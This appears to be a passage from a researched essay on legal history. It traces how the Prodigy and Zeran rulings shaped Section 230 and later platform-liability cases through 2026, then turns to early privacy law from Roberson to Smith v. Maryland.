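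Stratton asked for an early ruling on whether Prodigy was a publisher and whether Charles Epstein, the contractor who led the Money Talk board, was Prodigy's agent. On May 24, 1995, Justice Stuart Ain of New York's Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court, answered yes to both. Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter, circulated the opinion a week later.

Ain saw two differences between Prodigy and CompuServe. Prodigy had told the public that it controlled what appeared on its boards, and it had acted on that claim. Its software screened messages for offensive language, its guidelines barred notes that were insulting or in bad taste, and Board Leaders like Epstein could delete notes that broke the guidelines. Ain thought these were decisions about content, like a newspaper editor's, even though Prodigy's control was incomplete.

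Much of the evidence for the public claim was old. From 1990 Prodigy had marketed itself as a family service, and one of its executives had written newspaper articles comparing its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. The latest appeared in February 1993, about twenty months before the posts. Prodigy replied that its policy had changed and that its staff had long since stopped reading messages before they appeared. But it submitted neither documents nor a detailed account of the change, so Ain gave the old statements weight. Prodigy also urged Ain not to rule on a developing medium without a full record, but did not explain what facts it wanted to add.

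The two companies were more alike than the rulings suggest, since both used contractors who could delete posts under the company's standards. Under Prodigy's agreement with Epstein, Board Leaders were not its agents, but Ain treated him as one anyway because Prodigy directed how Board Leaders enforced its guidelines.

Ain also had to explain why a case about television was different. Apple growers had sued local stations for carrying a report on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. The stations had a contractual right to cut network programs, and on the West Coast they had three hours to do it. They had occasionally cut programs, though never *60 Minutes*. The court held that a power to censor does not create a duty to censor. Ain agreed with that decision and with *Cubby*, and wrote that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores. He considered Prodigy an exception because it had,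 in effect, created an editorial staff.

Under this exception, a service could increase its legal risk by moderating, even if it removed most defamatory messages. If Prodigy carried 60,000 messages a day and one in 100,000 were defamatory, it would carry about 220 defamatory messages a year. If its moderators caught nine out of ten, it could still be sued as the publisher of the remaining 22. Without moderators, it would carry all 220 but would have to answer only for those it knew or had reason to know about. Ain anticipated the objection that services would stop moderating, and answered that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

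Ain had not found Prodigy liable. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that the ruling allowed the case to go to trial on whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care.

Stratton won a ruling on Prodigy's legal status without first having to show that anyone had libeled it, and a trial on that question might have gone badly for the firm. Federal securities regulators had already investigated Stratton when Ain ruled (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace*, 1995). It was closed for fraud in April 1996, and its founders pleaded guilty to securities fraud and money laundering in 1999 (Wikipedia, *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Services Co*). Stepanyuk, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy Services*, writes that the posts turned out to be true, and a true statement is not defamatory. Ain's reasoning did not depend on Stratton's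 character, so an honest firm could have won the same ruling.

### The request to undo the ruling

Prodigy hired new lawyers, who asked Ain in July 1995 to reconsider the question with more evidence. Two Prodigy employees whose earlier testimony had helped Stratton gave sworn statements. One, Willard McDowell, said he had been "speculating" when he answered questions about Board Leaders. The other, Jennifer Ambrozek, who managed the bulletin boards, said the court had received a "false impression" of how much control Prodigy had over them.

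In late October, Stratton agreed to drop the suit and not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling. Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had hurt the firm's reputation, though its lawyers insisted this was not an apology, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Stratton also filed papers accepting Prodigy's account of the facts. It seems to have agreed to keep the suit formally open until Ain reversed the ruling or Prodigy had a chance to appeal, according to a November report in LDRC's *LibelLetter* (1995), a newsletter for lawyers who defend the press.

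On December 11, 1995, Ain refused to undo the ruling in *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Svcs. Co* (Ain, 1995). Ain first rejected the idea of erasing it as part of a settlement, quoting a New York appeal court that had relied on *Bonner Mall*, the shopping-mall case in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to erase a precedent because the parties had settled. Ain wrote that technology had outrun the law and that there was "a real need for some precedent". Erasing the ruling because the parties had lost interest would remove the only precedent New York had.

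Ain then refused to consider the new evidence. Under New York procedure, a party that wants a second ruling on new facts must give a good reason for not presenting them the first time. Prodigy had known these facts all along, and Ain did not accept its lawyer's explanation that leaving them out of the first set of papers was an "oversight".

The second reason is ordinary, because courts would never finish a case if losing parties could keep adding evidence. The first is harder to defend, since *Bonner Mall* concerned an appeal court's binding decision, while Ain's ruling bound no other judge. Ain also acknowledged "drastic differences" between the original papers and the new ones. The order therefore left in place, as guidance for the industry, a ruling based on facts that neither side still defended.

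Media lawyers saw a way around the ruling. LDRC advised that the order's own language should persuade other judges not to rely on Ain's findings. Those judges could limit the ruling to a hypothetical service that edited and took responsibility for everything on its site, which virtually no bulletin board did at the time. Doing so would probably have dealt with the oddities of the case, but Congress was already acting on the May ruling.

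### How the contrast became a statute

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, read about the Prodigy case in the *Wall Street Journal* and approached Ron Wyden, a Democratic congressman from Oregon. Stepanyuk recounts that Cox saw a "perverse incentive" in the case, since any online service would do best to avoid even modest moderation. Prodigy had lost because it tried to keep its boards decent, whereas CompuServe, which had little control over what it carried, had won. The two congressmen called their bill the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act.

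On August 4, 1995, the House of Representatives voted 420 to 4 to add the Cox-Wyden bill to a much larger telecommunications bill. Ain had ruled ten weeks earlier, and Prodigy's request to reopen the ruling was still pending. That day the House also adopted new crimes for indecent speech online, in a package with about forty unrelated amendments. The Cox-Wyden amendment did not affect those crimes, according to *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), a report that circulated on a mailing list. The amendment and the new crimes both ended up in the Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

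Section 230 protects online services in two main ways. First, nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, though an injured person can still sue the author. Second, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The first protection would have defeated Stratton's suit over posts that stayed up, because the suit rested on treating Prodigy as the publisher of a stranger's words.

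The report accompanying the final bill stated an intention to overturn the result in the Prodigy case, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007). Congress could have done that with a narrower law, providing only that moderating posts does not turn a distributor into a publisher. Prodigy would then have been in CompuServe's position, liable for what it knew or had reason to know. The law Congress passed bars treating a service as a publisher but does not mention distributors, so the first appeal court to interpret it had to decide whether a service that ignores a complaint can still be sued.

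Neither bulletin-board case had directly raised the problem of a service that receives a complaint and does nothing. CompuServe said it had received no complaint. Stratton argued that Epstein had been too slow to remove the posts, but the suit ended before any court considered how quickly a service must act. Congress therefore had no decided online case to show how such disputes arise when it legislated.

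Later accounts simplify both cases, making the choice between moderating and staying out of court look starker than it was. CompuServe had handed moderation of its forums to a contractor, but *Big Tech just dodged a major headache thanks to Supreme Court rulings*, an Associated Press explainer (Ortutay, 2023), says the company chose not to moderate them. Stratton won a preliminary ruling in a suit it later agreed to drop, but a Quartz article on chatbots (2026) says that Stratton won and that Prodigy became liable for every message it failed to catch.

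### Would an appeal have removed the problem?

Another suit against Prodigy offers some evidence. In September 1994, a month before the Money Talk posts, an imposter opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a 15-year-old Boy Scout. The imposter posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board and emailed a threat to a local scoutmaster. The police accepted that Lunney was not involved, and Prodigy closed the accounts and apologized. Lunney, through his father, sued Prodigy for defamation and negligence.

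An intermediate appeal court ruled for Prodigy in December 1998 in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Company* (FindLaw). The judges relied on a 1974 case in which a man had used two telephone lines to play recorded accusations against a bishop. Telephone company employees had dialed the numbers and listened, but the company left the lines running. New York's top court held that the company was not a publisher because it had taken no part in preparing the message.

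The *Lunney* judges concluded from that case that a service is a publisher only of messages it actually takes part in transmitting. They reasoned that deleting some posts does not make it the publisher of millions of others, and that a program that blocks certain words exercises no editorial judgment. They also concluded that even a publisher of this kind has a qualified privilege, so it is liable only if it knew the message was false. The judges openly disagreed with Ain, writing that Prodigy had been "punished" for doing badly something it had no duty to do.

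They also noted that in January 1994 Prodigy had abandoned the editorial efforts described in the Stratton case, and they took this to mean that Ain had decided on entirely different facts. But the Money Talk posts about Stratton appeared in October 1994, after the messages about Lunney. If the later record is right, the two courts saw different evidence, and Ain judged Prodigy partly on practices it had given up nine months before those posts. His ruling had other support, since Prodigy still had guidelines, screening software and Board Leaders that October.

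New York's top court upheld the result in December 1999 on narrower grounds. Rosenblatt (1999), in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co*, compared email to a telephone call but found bulletin boards more complicated, because some operators delay messages long enough to edit them. The court held that Prodigy was not a publisher in this case and declined to say whether another operator might be. It also declined to interpret Section 230, calling it "unwise to lurch prematurely into emerging issues" on a record that could not settle them.

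Appeals from Ain's court, in Nassau County, go to the same intermediate court that decided *Lunney*. The telephone precedent was already two decades old in 1995, and Ain had not discussed it. Prodigy would therefore have had a good chance of winning an appeal, and winning would have removed the incentive that worried Cox from New York law. New York's rule would then have been slightly less generous to online services than Section 230, since someone who could prove that a service knew a post was false would have had a claim.

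There are reasons to doubt this. The 1998 judges wrote after Congress had acted and noted that their decision was in "complete harmony" with the federal statute, so judges ruling in 1996 might have been less confident. Stratton could also point to a human moderator with power over the board, while Lunney had no evidence that anyone at Prodigy had approved the messages. And a New York decision would not have stopped judges in other states from finding Ain's reasoning persuasive.

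Timing was the larger obstacle, because Lunney's suit took five years to reach a final decision and the House voted ten weeks after Ain's ruling. Congress was already considering several versions of the Communications Decency Act when Ain ruled, and he warned in his opinion that federal law might displace his decision. Congress would probably have passed some law on online speech whatever happened to Prodigy, but that law might not have included this protection.

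A smaller change might have mattered more than an appeal. If Prodigy's first lawyers had submitted the statements from McDowell and Ambrozek in the spring of 1995, Ain might have found the facts in dispute and left the publisher question for trial. Cox would then have had no ruling against Prodigy to read about that summer, and CompuServe's win would have been the only decision on the subject.

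## Why did the first appeal ruling on Section 230 hold for so long, and what loosened it?

Section 230 left open whether an online service that ignored a complaint could still be liable as a distributor, and a Seattle man soon took that question to a federal appeal court.

### The T-shirt hoax

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with tasteless slogans about the attack on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board. The post told buyers to ask for "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. He got many angry calls, some of them death threats, but could not change the number because he ran a business from home. He complained to AOL that day and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared over the next few days. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.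 The next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer described the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call.

Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. He argued that AOL became liable as a distributor once he complained. A federal trial judge in Virginia ruled for AOL, and in November 1997 the Fourth Circuit agreed.

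In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that distributors are publishers held to a more lenient standard of liability, because everyone who passes on a libel publishes it. Zeran's claim against AOL as a distributor therefore still treated it as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids.

Wilkinson also thought that liability after a complaint would defeat the purpose of the statute. If a service receives a complaint and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the post is libelous and would cost it $50,000, leaving the post up costs $2,500 on average. Taking it down costs nothing, because nobody can sue the service for removing it. The service will take the post down even though it is probably lawful, so anyone who dislikes a post can get rid of it by complaining. A service that screened its own boards would also learn about more libels and expose itself to more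 suits, which would bring back the incentive not to screen that Congress had tried to remove.

Zeran lost before anyone had gathered evidence, so the court had no figures on how many complaints AOL received or what it cost to check them. Judge Wilkinson's statement that notices could create an "impossible burden" was therefore a prediction. The opinion was also broader than a libel case required, because it barred any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include choosing what to run, change or take down.

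Zeran's case became the first on the statute partly by accident. The hoax happened before the Prodigy ruling and before Section 230 existed. Zeran sued the radio station on January 4, 1996, but did not sue AOL until April 23, after the statute took effect on February 8. The court applied the statute because it covers suits brought after that date, whenever the events happened. If Zeran had also sued AOL in January, the company would have had a weaker claim to the statute's protection, and the first appeal ruling might have come from another dispute.

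### How the reading spread

The Fourth Circuit's decision bound only the federal courts in five states. In April 1998 a trial judge in Washington, D.C., outside that territory, ruled on a harder case. AOL was paying the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for a column and had the right to remove material from it, so it looked more like a newspaper than it had in Zeran's case. Drudge accused a White House aide, Sidney Blumenthal, of having abused his wife, and retracted the story the next day. The judge dismissed AOL from Blumenthal's suit, writing that Congress had chosen to protect such companies "whether wisely or not".

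Courts elsewhere did the same. The top courts of New York and California adopted or quoted Wilkinson's test of editorial functions. By one database's count, 346 later cases cite Wilkinson, and courts have followed the decision in virtually every case since, according to *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, a set of teaching materials from Open Casebook. By 2017 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took barely a sentence to reject a libel claim against Facebook under the rule, according to *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (Ballon, 2017).

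This could be an information cascade. Talley doubted that such cascades are common because later courts can check the published reasons for a ruling, as they could with Wilkinson's. But courts that check the reasons don't always decide the question afresh. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court found "ample room for disagreement" about the statute's scope and still followed the uniform view of the federal courts. That uniformity also kept the question away from the U.S. Supreme Court, which mostly takes cases on which lower courts disagree.

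### Was the reading right?

The best argument for Wilkinson's reading is that it fits both the legal meaning of "publisher" and the purposes written into the statute. The statute's sponsors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, have long said that the court read their law correctly, according to Techdirt's *Clarence Thomas Doesn't Like Section 230, Adding To His Anti-Free Speech Legacy* (2020). Later statements by two sponsors are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant in 1996. Congress left Wilkinson's reading alone when it amended the statute in 2018 to allow more suits over sex trafficking, which gives the reading some support.

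Justice Clarence Thomas made the case against it in October 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute between two software companies. Thomas (2020), in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, argued that courts had relied on policy to give companies more protection than the text does. He made three points about the text:

- The same 1996 act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else created it. Congress would hardly have abolished distributor liability by implication in an act that expressly imposed it.
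- The Prodigy ruling had used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms. If Congress was responding to that ruling, it probably used "publisher" in the same sense.
- The next part of Section 230, on removing posts, provides that no service "shall be held liable". Congress could have used those words for posts that stay up, and it did not.

The third point seems the strongest. The first is weaker because Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, although Thomas noted that people could also bring civil suits over that crime. He acknowledged that a leading treatise, the same one Wilkinson relied on, describes distributors as a kind of publisher. In *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, the law professor Eric Goldman called the statement procedurally troubling because no party had briefed the issue.

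Other critics blame the appeal court's free-speech reasoning. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the trial judge relied on the goal of encouraging services to monitor content, but that Wilkinson went well beyond this by finding a broad aim of promoting speech in an act written to restrict indecency.

Copyright gives a rough test of Wilkinson's prediction, because Section 230 does not cover it. Under a 1998 law, a service can avoid damages for its users' infringement by promptly removing material after a complaint. Large services handle enormous numbers of these notices, so the burden is not impossible, but they also take down some lawful material to be safe, as Wilkinson expected.

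It is hard to blame the rule on odd facts, since Zeran was a very sympathetic plaintiff, an innocent man who had complained on the first day and received death threats. A first case with a full record on how services handle complaints might have gone differently. So might a case before a different panel, since the text can support either reading. In England, the judge in *Godfrey v. Demon Internet* (1999) reached the opposite result, denying a defense to an internet provider that had left up a forged post after a complaint. But the English statute expressly withheld the defense from anyone who knew about the libel, so the difference comes more from the statutes than from the first cases.

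### The Supreme Court's first attempt

The Supreme Court heard its first Section 230 case 27 years after the law passed. In 2015 Islamic State terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, including Nohemi Gonzalez, an American. Her family sued Google under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism claim triple damages from anyone who knowingly gave the attackers substantial help. They argued that Google's YouTube had helped the group spread its videos. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. According to Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*, the justices agreed to decide whether the statute covers a service's targeted recommendations of what others post.

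They also took a companion case in which Twitter argued that similar allegations did not amount to helping terrorists. Twitter won, which also decided the Gonzalez case, because her family had conceded that their main allegations were materially the same. In the Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), an unsigned three-page opinion, the justices declined to address how Section 230 applied to a complaint that appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief". They set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back.

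Gonzalez was therefore an odd case to choose. A defense matters only if the plaintiff would otherwise have a claim, and to have one, this family had to prove that a video site had knowingly assisted a massacre. An ordinary negligence suit by an injured user would have been a better test. Gonzalez also would not have directly tested Wilkinson's reading, because the question was about recommendations rather than ignored complaints.

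The Court has since turned down other chances to interpret Section 230. In 2024 it refused to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc.*, a suit over a teacher who had used Snapchat to groom a student. Thomas dissented, repeating that lower courts had protected platforms from responsibility for their own conduct. In October 2025 the Court also refused to hear *M.P. v. Meta* (cited in TechFreedom, 2026), in which the Fourth Circuit, still following its 1997 decision, had ruled against the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

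### Suing over the design

Lawyers for injured people found a way around Section 230 that did not require any court to overrule *Zeran*. The statute bars claims that treat a company as the publisher of someone else's words, so the lawyers sued over what the company itself had built.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash in Wisconsin that killed three young men. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Parents alleged that Snap, Snapchat's maker, knew many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead because the suit treated Snap as the maker of a dangerous product. Snap could have removed the filter without checking any messages. Midpage's case summary, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes the decision as covering claims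 "based solely on design features unrelated to content".

The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" she had seen in a video that TikTok recommended to her. The court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were its own speech, and the law covers only liability for what others provide. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that described a platform's selection of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. Technology companies had argued for that description to defeat state regulation, and a plaintiff now used it against one of them. It might still help TikTok, which could claim constitutional protection for its recommendations. The Second Circuit had held in 2019 that Section 230 covers recommendations, and in 2025 a New York appeal court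 declined to follow *Anderson* in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025). The distinction between a company's own output and other people's also matters for chatbots, but those cases raise separate issues.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found for a plaintiff on the design theory. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She sued over features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

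Meta asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict, arguing that KGM was addicted to what other people posted and not to the platform itself (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused in June. She pointed out that the jury had heard repeated instructions not to consider content, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*).

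Meta's argument has some force. An endless feed of posts that nobody wanted to read would presumably addict nobody, so the harm depends on the content as well as the design. But a company could change many such features without reading any posts, for example by limiting how long videos play unprompted. ABC News reported that Meta appealed on July 7 and YouTube about a week later. The verdict sets no precedent, but a published decision on the appeal would bind California's trial courts, where Sunil counted more than 3,300 similar suits.

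### A defense to liability

Families, school districts and states have filed about 2,400 more suits that are in federal court in California. The trial judge there dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue, and Meta appealed immediately. A defendant usually cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, except to protect a right that a trial would destroy, such as some government officials' right not to face trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right.

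On August 10, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel disagreed and dismissed the appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned in the opinion (FindLaw, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*) that Section 230 is a defense to liability, which an appeals court can still uphold after a trial. When Congress wants to protect someone from being sued at all, she wrote, it does so explicitly. For example, a law on public health emergencies makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

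Meta pointed to a sentence in Section 230 providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen thought this sentence merely overlapped with the rest of the statute, because Congress had added it late, as part of what a committee report called minor modifications. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, says the panel got this wrong and the committee added the sentence specifically to head off lawsuits. In Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories* on the website Techdirt, Mike Masnick argued that early dismissal was the most valuable thing the statute provided, because a small website may delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of a long case, even one it would eventually win.

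Meta also cited about two decades of Ninth Circuit opinions that called Section 230 an immunity from suit. Nguyen replied that the court had used the word "somewhat loosely" and had never decided whether a company could appeal early, so those remarks were not binding. EFF objected that the panel had not dealt with a 2008 decision in which a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges wrote that the law must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The objection is serious, but the 2008 case was about which websites the statute covers, not when a company may appeal, so under a narrow test of what counts as a holding, the panel was free to depart from it.

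The panel did not decide whether Section 230 covers the design claims. It also refused to delay the first federal trial, for which jury selection was due to start in Oakland two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the companies will have to wait until a case ends to appeal.

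This will probably change which disputes lead to precedents. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can still appeal at once, as Zeran did, with no evidence in the record. A company that loses the same argument now has to go through a trial before it can appeal, and many companies will prefer to settle. Appeals that follow a trial will give judges much more information than Wilkinson had, but there may be few of them.

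### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 Payton Gendron, a white man who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives brought four suits against social media companies, alleging that the companies' addictive platforms had helped radicalize him. A mid-level appeals court voted three to two in 2025 to dismiss the suits, relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

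On November 23, 2026, New York's top court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The majority ruled for Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit without relying on Section 230, holding that the shooting was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. It relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints had not specified which features of those services were addictive.

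The majority added a footnote stating that its conclusion was "limited to the unusual facts of this case", in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the shooter and not the people suing. The judges seem to have worried that lower courts would use a case about a mass murderer to throw out suits by addicted teenagers. Courts can limit a ruling to its facts years later, but this court did so in the ruling itself.

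The reason is the 3-1-3 split described in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026). Three judges joined only the unsigned six-paragraph majority opinion. Three dissented, in an opinion by Judge Jenny Rivera, and would have let the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit go forward. Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for the companies but agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the platforms were wrongfully designed to be addictive. Goldman guesses that Halligan changed sides and that the majority added the footnote to win her vote.

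Four of the seven judges therefore accept that designing an addictive platform can be a legal wrong, though their view is not a holding because the plaintiffs lost on other grounds. Halligan also questioned how much is still settled by the New York court's 2011 decision, which adopted Wilkinson's test of "traditional editorial functions". Halligan wrote that the test did little to show whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as an editorial function.

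The footnote leaves other people with little guidance on whether social media platforms are products under product liability law. The New York Court of Appeals had agreed to consider that question, according to its *Case Issue Statements* (2026). The mid-level court had held that they are not products, and the Court of Appeals resolved the Buffalo cases without deciding the question.

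## How did early photograph, wiretap and phone-record cases shape privacy law?

By the start of the twentieth century, photography and cheap printing had made it easy to put a stranger's face on an advertisement. In 1902, more than a century before its Buffalo decision, New York's Court of Appeals heard the case of Abigail Roberson, whose face the Franklin Mills Company had put on about 25,000 flour posters without asking her. Nothing on the posters was false, so she could not sue for libel. Instead she claimed that the company had violated her right to privacy. Louis Brandeis and Samuel Warren, two Boston lawyers, had argued for such a right in an 1890 article, but no state's top court had recognized one.

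Two lower courts sided with Roberson, but the Court of Appeals ruled against her four to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no precedent for a right to privacy and worried that a right covering pictures might also cover written descriptions of people or remarks about their looks. He thought the legislature could draw a better line. The New York Times called the company's conduct a "savage and horrible practice", as *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Publicity Law* recounts. In 1903 the legislature made it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue.

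Georgia's top court considered the same question in 1905. A newspaper advertisement for New England Life Insurance had shown Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, as a healthy man who had bought a policy, next to a sickly man who had not. Pavesich had never bought one. The judges ruled for him unanimously, rejected the reasoning in Roberson's case and recognized a general right to privacy that was not limited to advertising. Pavesich had a somewhat stronger case than Roberson, since the advertisement attributed false statements to him and he could also sue for libel. But the court treated privacy as a separate claim that did not depend on the falsehood.

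By the mid-1950s courts in more than a dozen other states had recognized a right like Georgia's, while Utah and Virginia had passed statutes like New York's. New York's judges have consistently held that the 1903 law is the state's only privacy right. In 1988 a New York Post photographer sneaked onto the grounds of a psychiatric hospital and photographed a patient, Pamela Howell, beside a woman from a notorious child-killing case. Howell had kept her stay secret from all but her close family. She sued and lost because the 1903 law covers only advertising and trade, not news photographs. In most other states she could have sued over the publication of private facts, though a judge might still have found the picture newsworthy.

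This is a stronger example of lock-in than the hop-picker patent rule, because the narrow rule has persisted, a single vote would have changed the result, and the absurd lawsuits that Parker feared did not overwhelm the states that went the other way. The statute that overrode the ruling also helped keep the right narrow, because lawmakers drafted it with a face on a flour poster in mind and judges then treated it as the legislature's complete answer. Still, a narrow right leaves newspapers freer, so some New Yorkers would defend the rule on its merits.

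### A bootlegger's telephones

Brandeis was a Supreme Court justice by 1928, when the Court decided its first wiretapping case, *Olmstead v. United States*. Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant, ran a smuggling business that sold more than $2 million worth of liquor a year during Prohibition. Federal agents listened to the gang's telephones for months. They attached their wires in the basement of Olmstead's office building and in the streets near the men's homes, without entering any home or office.

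The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that the agents had only listened, without entering a house or taking papers, and that the telephone wires outside a house were no more part of it than the highways were. Brandeis dissented, writing that the amendment secured "the right to be let alone" and applied to unjustified intrusions "whatever the means employed".

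Olmstead was an unsympathetic person to argue for everyone's privacy, and Taft worried openly about helping criminals escape. But the position of the wires mattered even more to the rule. If the agents had broken into the office to attach them, Olmstead could have won without the Court ruling on wiretapping. Because they stayed outside, the Court had to rule on wiretapping itself, and its trespass rule covered every telephone in the country.

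The rule led to odd distinctions as listening devices improved. In 1942 the Court held that agents could press a sensitive microphone against an office wall from the room next door. In 1961 it held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by pushing a spike with a microphone into a shared wall until it touched a heating duct.

Taft had written that Congress could ban wiretap evidence. The Communications Act of 1934 made it illegal to intercept a message and divulge it, and in 1937 the Supreme Court held that the law barred evidence from federal wiretaps in court. The Justice Department read the law as forbidding only doing both, so its agents kept tapping telephones but did not use the recordings at trial.

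The Court abandoned the trespass rule after 39 years, in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a gambler's calls. The majority held that this was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion supplied the test that courts still use. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. Congress responded the next year with a law that made private wiretapping a crime. The law let judges approve police wiretaps for listed offenses if ordinary methods would not work and officers tried not to record irrelevant calls.

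### From informers to phone companies

The new test did not settle how much privacy people could expect in records that a company kept about them. The Court answered that question by analogy with cases about informers. Jimmy Hoffa, head of the Teamsters union, had talked freely in front of a colleague who was reporting to the government. In 1966 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect Hoffa's misplaced trust in that colleague.

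*United States v. Miller* (1976) extended this idea to banks. Federal agents investigating Mitch Miller, who was making untaxed whiskey in Georgia, subpoenaed copies of his checks and deposit slips from two banks, and nobody told him. The Court held that a depositor who reveals his affairs to another person "takes the risk" that the person will pass the information to the government. The comparison with Hoffa was strained, because a federal law required banks to keep many of these records. In 1978 Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which usually requires federal agencies to notify a bank's customer and allow time for an objection in court before getting the records. The act does not require a warrant or bind state or local police.

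According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the phone-record case, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), someone robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore on March 5, 1976, and then began making threatening and obscene calls to her. She had seen a 1975 Monte Carlo near the robbery. During one call, the man told her to step onto her porch, and she saw the same car drive slowly past. On March 16, police spotted a man who matched her description of the robber driving a 1975 Monte Carlo, and they traced its license plate to Michael Lee Smith.

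The next day, without a warrant, police had the phone company install a pen register, a device that recorded the numbers dialed from Smith's home. It recorded a call to McDonough that day. Police then got a warrant to search the house and found a phone book with a page turned down to her name. She picked Smith out of a lineup on March 19, two days after the company installed the device.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, applied Harlan's two-part test. First, he doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay private, since they have to give the numbers to the phone company and see their long-distance calls listed on their bills. Second, he wrote that any such expectation would be unreasonable, because people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily turn over to third parties. Lawyers call this rule the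 third-party doctrine.

Smith's lawyers had conceded that a caller who asked a human operator to place a call would have no claim. Blackmun answered that switching equipment was the operator's modern counterpart. Smith also pointed out that the company did not usually record local calls like the one to McDonough, but Blackmun replied that constitutional rights should not depend on a company's billing practices.

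Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that people accept a risk only if they have a choice. The informer cases involved people who had chosen whom to confide in, but someone who needs a telephone cannot avoid the phone company. Justice Potter Stewart warned that a list of the numbers someone called could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life."

The police already had a description of the robber, the car and its owner's name, so they could probably have gotten a warrant. A narrow ruling would have had the same effect on Smith's case. Blackmun stressed that a pen register could not pick up a conversation or even show whether anyone had answered. But later courts quoted his sentence about information turned over to third parties, which set no limit on the kind of information, the length of time or the number of people.

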